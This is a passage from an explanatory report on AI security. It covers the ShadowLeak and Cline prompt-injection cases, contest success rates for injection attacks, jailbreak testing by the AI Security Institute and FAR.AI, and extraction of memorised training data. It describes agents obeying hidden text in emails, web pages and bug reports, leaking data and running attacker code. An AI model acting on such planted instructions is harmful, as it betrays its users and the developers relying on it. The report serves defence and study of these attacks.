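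The fix mainly blocked the routes by which data could leave. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping the overlooked links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly let companies stop Copilot from using outside emails in some settings. Vendors usually fixed the other flaws that Willison has collected by blocking such routes too. This works against the known route, but leaves the model as likely as before to follow instructions in a hostile email.

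ShadowLeak, discovered soon afterwards, was another way to extract data. An email with hidden text got ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to look for sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and then visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, and that there were no known victims.

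### The Cline incident of February 2026

Cline is an open-source programming assistant. Its developers distribute one version through npm, a public registry from which programmers install software packages. In December 2025 they set up a workflow on GitHub in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, read each new bug report and drafted a response. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The workflow pasted the report's title straight into the prompt and let Claude run commands on the machine hosting the workflow. That same month, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* described a similar weakness in other automated workflows on GitHub.

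In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) described how an attacker could use a hostile title to steal the credentials for publishing Cline. Claude's workflow had few permissions and could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could get Claude to run a program that flooded the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, and then replace them with doctored ones. The next nightly release would load the doctored files, which could then steal the credentials. Khan tried the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude ran his code every time.

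He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply, so he published it on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the developers removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials. But they deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used it to publish a new version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without asking users. The version stayed up for about eight hours, and programmers downloaded it some 4,000 times, according to a post relayed by LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no malicious code in it and no theft of user data.

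The evidence that prompt injection led to the theft is circumstantial, although LWN's headline treats it as fact. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* uses archived GitHub records to show that someone filed a bug report containing an injection on 28 January. A few days later, Cline's nightly releases began to fail in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of a doctored cache. On 10 February he received an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials. He calls the bug-report workflow the most obvious way in, but is not sure the attacker used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the credential, and the AI Incident Database qualifies its attribution to prompt injection with "reportedly".

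Injection is still the most likely explanation. If it is right, one line of text from a stranger led to unauthorised software being installed on other people's computers, and the damage was slight only because the attacker chose a harmless program. Ordinary mistakes unrelated to language models also contributed a great deal. Cline ignored a warning for over five weeks and then failed to revoke a credential.

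### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Most published cases are demonstrations like EchoLeak, in which researchers build an attack and tell the vendor. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it. Willison lists cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and several other companies between April 2023 and February 2025. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome.

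Attacks by real adversaries became easier to find in 2026. In July the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. By October another company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both their human readers and AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

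One criminal campaign combined invoice fraud with prompt injection. On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security, which protects companies' email, observed fake invoices for around $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes emails with the usual features of invoice fraud: an impersonated executive, an invented earlier conversation, and a discount about to expire. The emails also contained instructions that a person could not see but an email agent could read. The fraud could have worked on a person without these instructions, so the criminals had little to lose by adding them, even if the instructions rarely worked.

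Counts of such attempts are rising. Check Point, also a security company, recorded about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, close to 1% of all the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles. Some of the increase may come from better detection or wider use of agents, and the detected injections may have had no effect. But the victim of a successful theft can receive a normal-looking answer and notice nothing to report, so the shortage of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked.

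Consumer agents give attackers more to exploit. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects ("OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse", Fortune, December 2026). Someone who takes over such an agent could spend the user's money. Meta launched a rival, Muse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), by a Meta engineer, explained in detail how Muse works so that users could judge how far to trust it. In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private conversations.

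### How often attacks succeed

The largest measurement comes from a contest that Zou and colleagues ran in March and April 2025 with the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, a set of rules, and a specific violation for the attacker to cause. The attackers did not know which model they faced, and could refine their attacks as they went. Automated judges decided whether an attack had succeeded, and people reviewed appeals.

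| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopting a forbidden goal | 7.0% | not tested |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. Developers want the reverse, since a stranger's text should carry less authority than the user's. Part of the gap may come from the scenarios, which differed between the two kinds of attack. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model and in every scenario, and larger or more capable models were not consistently safer.

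Dziemian and colleagues followed with a contest on indirect injection alone, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to get the agent to do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the agent's final answer from revealing what had happened. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against agents that worked on code (2.5%).

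Attacks that succeeded against a strong model tended to work on other models too. When the researchers tried the other models with 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who develops attacks against the best-defended product may therefore be able to use them against many others without extra work.

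Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks varied widely between settings. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical screen and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The same model resisted every conflicting tool output in McCauley and colleagues' tests, which used fixed templates.

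Results improved in the following months. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that attacks on Fable 5 in programming tasks had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning they took account of the defence they faced, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also states in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark run by Gray Swan.

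### Why the rates cannot be compared

These figures are not enough to establish a trend in how easy the models are to attack. In programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.41%, worse than the 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 four months earlier. Claude Opus 4.8, which came between them, scored worse than both. The models may have got worse and then better, but a harder test in June would explain the numbers just as well.

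Even a single contest yields very different rates for the same model, depending on what the researchers count. These are from Dziemian and colleagues:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded in the contest | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Selected successful attacks, from all models, that worked when run again | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% | 100% |

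The first measure includes every clumsy attempt by a beginner, the second includes only attacks that have already worked somewhere, and the third rises with the number of people who try.

A difference in denominators can look like a trend. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7%, but they divide by user sessions, each of which can probably contain several attempts. Per attempt, their rate is 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), close to the 3.2% in the later contest. The later contest's rate rises to 12.8% if only the attacks that participants chose to submit for judging are counted. Comparing the 12.7% from 2025 with the 3.2% from 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that agents had become four times safer in a year.

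The tests also differ in how much they help the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the conversation so far and told them exactly which action to trigger, information that a stranger emailing someone would not have. But their attackers had only one turn, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The researchers describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

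Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure in the table, and Fable 5's rate was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's on the same card. To estimate the risk to a particular mailbox from such a rate, one would also need to know how many hostile emails arrive, how well the attackers know the assistant, and what the assistant can send, delete or buy.

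## Jailbreaks and how they differ from prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the user, who breaks the developer's rules.

Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection targets applications that join trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model itself. Schulhoff (2024) wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had thought of jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection until an online conversation changed his mind. Usage is still unsettled, and OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications groups the two together, according to Promptfoo's *Prompt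 Injection vs Jailbreaking*.

Willison's definitions do not separate the two attacks in every case. Most chatbots have a system prompt, so a user who jailbreaks a chatbot is also adding untrusted text to trusted text. The attacks are easier to tell apart by who attacks, who is harmed and whose rule the attacker breaks.

| Attack | Attacker | Usual victim | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People the user harms with the output | The model developer's limits on content |
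| Direct prompt injection | The user | The application's developer or its other users | The system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone who wrote content the model reads | The user | The wishes of the user and the application's developer |

Jailbreaks and prompt injection also need different remedies. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still fall for a jailbreak, because the request is an instruction from the user. Restricting what an assistant can read or send also does little when the answer itself is harmful.

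### Two hard cases

Suppose a shop's system prompt tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products and never to offer discounts. A customer gets it to write a history essay and then to promise him 90% off. The model's developer doesn't object to essays or discounts, and the same model would write the essay in another product. The customer has overridden the shop's rules, so this is a direct prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the same distinction, with separate tests for jailbreaks and for users' attempts to get around a system message.

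Developers blur the distinction by also training models to obey system prompts, so in a sense the developer did train the model to refuse the discount. A practical test is whether the model would comply with the same request without the system prompt. If it would, the customer has only overridden the shop's instructions. If it would still refuse, as with a request to explain how to make a nerve agent, a customer who gets the shop's chatbot to comply has also jailbroken the model.

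In the other case, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the agent write instructions for a weapon. The user didn't ask for those instructions, so this is an indirect injection, even though the output is typical of a jailbreak. For the attack to work, the model had to treat the hidden text as an instruction and then follow it, even though it should refuse such an instruction from anyone. That may partly explain why, in the contest run by Zou and colleagues, indirect attacks produced forbidden content less often than forbidden actions.

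If the user had written the page herself to get the instructions, it would be an indirect jailbreak. The page could be identical in both cases, so a program that examines only the text cannot tell them apart.

### Why refusal training can fail

Refusal training, like training against prompt injection, covers only a small sample of what people could write, while pre-training covers a far wider range of text. A model may therefore understand a harmful request, and be able to answer it, in a form it never learned to refuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models directly answered some harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

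Making models more capable does not by itself close these gaps. The Institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from Zou and colleagues' contest. The scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Refusal training also conflicts with making models helpful. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions, and a model that refuses both is of little use to the researcher. Attackers can exploit this by making a harmful request look like one the model should help with. Figures from OpenAI's biology tests, reported in the GPT-5.6 card and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show the tension between refusal and helpfulness.

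| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |

One figure rose and the other fell from each model to the next. SecureBio, an outside tester, found the same pattern when it compared the last two models with their safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Still, a gain on one aim does not always require a loss on the other, since Astra did better on both measures in the table than GPT-5.5 and its two predecessors.

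### The AI Safety Institute's tests of May 2024

In May 2024, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which reports tests of five models already in public use. It identifies the models only by colour and gives jailbreak results for four of them.

The researchers took harmful questions from a public collection, HarmBench, and from a private set that asked for information with little legitimate use. They asked each model the questions first without an attack and then with one. They developed one attack for each model, tuning it on a small set of questions and testing it on others to check that it worked more generally. An automated grader and human experts judged whether the model had complied. The researchers scored either the model's first answer or the most compliant of five.

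Most of the models rarely complied when asked plainly, although one complied with up to 28% of the private questions. Under attack, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports a range of 90% to 100%. A single attempt would have succeeded less often, but the attacks were simple and used only the ordinary interface for sending requests.

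A jailbreak would matter less if it also made the model's answers wrong. The researchers had no answer key for the harmful questions, so they tried the attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects. Accuracy on those questions did not fall substantially, which suggests that the harmful answers were often correct too.

### Expert time in the Frontier AI Trends Report

By December 2025 the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on many different harmful requests. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

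For some systems, however, finding such an attack had become much more laborious. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. For the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack then worked on 98% of requests. For the newer one, the expert had to invent an attack, which took over seven hours and worked on 89%. The Institute made three other comparisons of the time an expert needed:

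| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Company, with requests in the same category | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Subject of the requests, on the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

The forty-fold rise comes from comparing only one pair of leading models, and it partly reflects the older model's failure to block an attack that was already public. The table also shows that the improvement was narrow, since a model that resisted an expert for five hours on biology was jailbroken in ten minutes on another subject. The Institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and where they use the strongest ones.

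Expert hours also measure only how long it takes to discover an attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one, but a novice can copy a published attack until the company blocks it.

### Tests in 2026

The Institute's later tests do not show the time continuing to rise. In 2026 the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that took an agent several steps. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

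The Institute then tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it reported. OpenAI disclosed in July that the testers had found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. The testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the safeguard policy and live feedback on what the safeguards had flagged. These results concern hacking, so they do not show a decline from the seven hours for biology. The Institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

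In February the AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such techniques spread, the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak will become a less reliable measure of how much effort an attack takes.

The research non-profit FAR.AI measures how much money it takes to find a jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers split known jailbreaks into parts and had software recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field they tested cost $58, and finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude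 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the Institute's because the two tested different kinds of attack. FAR.AI simulated an attacker who puts in little effort and recombines known tricks, while the Institute's experts invented attacks and could see how the safeguards responded. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems well protected against casual attackers, but not against skilled ones with inside information. The price for Grok 4.5 matters more than either result to anyone who wants a harmful answer and doesn't care which model it comes from.

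OpenAI reported that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own test set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of OpenAI's tests favour newer models, because they use prompts designed to break older ones. Stronger evidence comes from four private companies that attacked Astra before its release in September 2026. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the jailbreak to leave the model's skills intact. However, OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacking software, and it took measures against them.

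### Is a jailbreak a security vulnerability?

On one view, jailbreaking is a matter of content moderation, and calling it a security problem exaggerates it. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets text on his own screen, some of which he could have found in a library, without reading anyone else's email or damaging anyone else's files. What counts as a jailbreak also depends on company policy. If the developer permitted a kind of content, the "vulnerability" would disappear without any change to the model.

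Bypassing a policy can still be a security breach, since ordinary access control also depends on what an owner has decided to allow. A file, for example, is confidential because someone has restricted it. The absence of a direct victim is a better objection, but the safeguards exist largely to protect people outside the conversation. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans, and also mentions jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals.

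Governments have begun to treat jailbreaks as security matters. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the NCSC examined whether procedures for disclosing software vulnerabilities could also work for attacks that bypass safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) connects the order to a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

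It makes sense to call a jailbreak a vulnerability in the safeguards, and to judge its severity by what it lets the user do. A jailbreak that only makes a model swear is trivial. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges and the attacker would have to keep finding new jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak removes that need, and can do so without making the model less skilled. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, and 83.6% without the jailbreak. The jailbreak's success rate with blocking on was 10% at first and zero after repairs.

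### When the weights are public

A user who wants an open-weight model to answer requests it was trained to refuse can download the model and alter it. According to the AI Security Institute, basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply, and the user can switch off any monitoring program that came with the model. This is not strictly a jailbreak, because the user changes the model instead of finding an input that gets past its refusals. The developer also can't repair copies that other people hold, or close the account of someone who misuses one.

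A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps some control, because it can filter inputs and outputs, and its customers can only send text, so they still need a jailbreak to get forbidden content. But attackers can practise jailbreaks on a private copy of the model for as long as they like without the company noticing.

One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. The Institute describes early evidence that this can work while preserving harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice.

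Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Strong safeguards on a new closed model can therefore delay misuse of its hacking abilities, but perhaps only for months. The Institute argues that even a short delay gives defenders useful time to prepare.

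## Leakage of training data through memorisation

A language model can write out some of its training data word for word. Researchers have recovered people's phone numbers and nearly all of a novel this way. Keeping private or dangerous text out of the training data leaves a model with less to reveal, but developers collect far more material than they can check. These leaks can happen even if nobody has tampered with the training data. They differ from leaks of text supplied at the time of use, such as an email in the prompt, because the leaked text is in the model itself.

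### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model memorises training text when it stores particular passages in its parameters and can reproduce them. In extraction, an attacker prompts the model and it outputs that text. Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker already has a record and learns only whether it was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text.

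A model also learns general facts, and this is not a leak. For example, GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, could complete a San Francisco address with a correct postcode. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes general facts from leaks by counting the training documents that contain the text. A postcode that appears on thousands of pages is common knowledge. The fewer the documents, the more likely the model has stored something it should not have, such as a private person's phone number that appears on only one page.

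Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, draw the line with information theory. For a text x, they define

unintended memorisation = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest encoding of x, θ is a reference model that captures the general patterns of the data, and θ̂ is the model under test. If θ̂ makes the encoding shorter than general patterns alone would allow, it holds information about that particular text. A correct answer to a sum adds nothing, because a model that can do arithmetic doesn't need to have seen the sum before.

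By one measure, small GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text may take up 7 terabytes. It could therefore memorise only a small part of that text. Earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorise, cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), range from 0.1% to 10%.

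A model's output can match its training data without the model having memorised it. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it has seen the sentence before, and short phrases are often easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare training text with similar text the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of passages from Wikipedia and checked whether its continuations matched the originals exactly.

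| Length of the continuation | Passages in the training data | Passages from entries dated after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens could be guesswork. At 50 tokens almost none of it is, and the only 50-token match among the later passages was text the model had seen elsewhere. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words.

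### Repetition, model size and context

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured what makes extraction more likely. The researchers used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and share a public training set. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They chose many passages that were repeated in the training data, so their results are better evidence of trends than of the overall amount of memorisation.

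A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have not memorised, so the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the difference must therefore come from memorisation.

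Repetition had a similar effect, with extraction rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies. The copies can all be in one document. In the GPT-2 study, one web page listed the same links many times. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every link tested that occurred at least 33 times, and the smallest model reproduced none without extra help.

A longer prompt also makes a model more likely to reproduce memorised text, because it narrows down what could come next. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. *Shared Path* (2025) found the same effect in multilingual models. It also found that the largest model in one family memorised less than a smaller one.

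These studies observed models that others had trained. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained its own and inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts into the training data, each a randomly chosen number of times from 0 to 256. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set. A password that appeared once was memorised less well in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by adding more data and by putting sensitive material first, though leaving it out is safer.

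### The chance of success over many attempts

Most of these tests give the model one attempt and always take the most probable next token. Real products usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates how likely an attacker is to get the text at least once in a given number of attempts.

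Suppose that the model produces the target text with probability q on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − q, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model produces a memorised text in 1% of attempts, the probability that the text appears at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The probability reaches 95% after 299 attempts, a number that anyone who can automate the requests can easily make.

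Researchers can calculate q by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token of the target, rather than running the model hundreds of times. A passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a q of about 0.5%. In one passage from Hayes and colleagues' tests, one correct token was only the second most probable, so the standard test failed to extract it. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the passage on each attempt, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

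The formula leaves out whether the attacker would recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Someone can test a credit card number by trying to use it, but a diagnosis is much harder to check.

Some memorised text is practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, judging by how much more probable its passages were than those of a later book by the same author. Only 12.3% of the novel was in passages that the model had a 95% chance of reproducing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting the least probable memorised passages would take longer than the age of the universe. They therefore count text as "extractably memorised" only if an attacker could get it within a realistic number of attempts.

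### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In the 2020 study, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2. They ranked these by signs of memorisation, such as being far more predictable to the model than to a standard file-compression program. They picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them online, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They found memorised text in 604 of the candidates, and in 67% of those picked by the best method.

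Much of the memorised text was news, software licences and error logs, but 46 samples named individuals outside the news, and 16 gave contact details for private persons. One sample contained the usernames from an online conversation that appeared in a single training document. The web pages were public, so the experiment exposed no new secrets. However, it showed that a model could memorise specific text without the usual statistical signs of overfitting, which many people had assumed were necessary for memorisation.

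Chatbots at first seemed less likely to leak training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted the model behind ChatGPT with random snippets and found that only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to long passages copied from the web. They then found an unusual type of request that made the model drop its conversational style and produce raw text, which raised the rate about 150-fold. For $200 they extracted over 10,000 distinct passages.

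The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of text from the web. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, twice the longest accidental overlap they had found in news articles. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Post-training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it. The attack worked only on that model. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published.

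### Whole books

Average rates can hide very uneven memorisation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

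Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, though it had memorised far more of some books than others. Passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 90.9% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who had sued Meta. The researchers also extracted nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book by prompting the model with its first few words. As a check, they tried books published after the model was trained, and extracted only copyright notices and well-known quotations.

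These models had no safeguards against copying. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial models that had them, and published the results in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening of a book and asked for the rest, jailbreaking the model if it refused. They then kept asking it to continue, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

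| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. All four models are now old, so the results do not show how well current products resist the same method. They do show that a model can output an entire book even with all of a company's safeguards in place.

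A famous novel is also an easy target because copies and quotations are all over the web, and the attacker knows how it begins and can check the result. The attacker has none of these advantages with a private record that appeared only once in the training data.

Users can also receive memorised text without trying to. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared prompts taken from training documents with ordinary sentences. When the prompt was the start of a training document, 0.14% to 0.52% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. With ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% were. With no prompt, copying was often as common as with the training-document prompts, but most of the copied text was licences, code and templates.

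Fine-tuning, which companies sell so that customers can adapt a model, may also expose memorised text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 outputs for every excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that may have revealed some of the wording, and the study did not include a comparison with unseen books. These objections make the 85–90% figure unreliable, but Cooper accepts that the longest copied passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and that fine-tuning can bring out text a chatbot would not otherwise output.

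### Removing duplicates and differential privacy

Since repetition increases memorisation, developers can remove repeated text before training. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that this can cut memorisation by up to a factor of ten and also improve the model. The main drawback is having to search a vast amount of text for copies.

The benefit of removing duplicates is less dependable than the survey suggests. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Memorised text made up 0.55% of the ordinary version's output and 0.60% of the output of the version trained without duplicates. Removing duplicate documents also leaves repetition within a single document, such as the list of links that GPT-2 memorised, and models sometimes memorise text that occurs only a few times.

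Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

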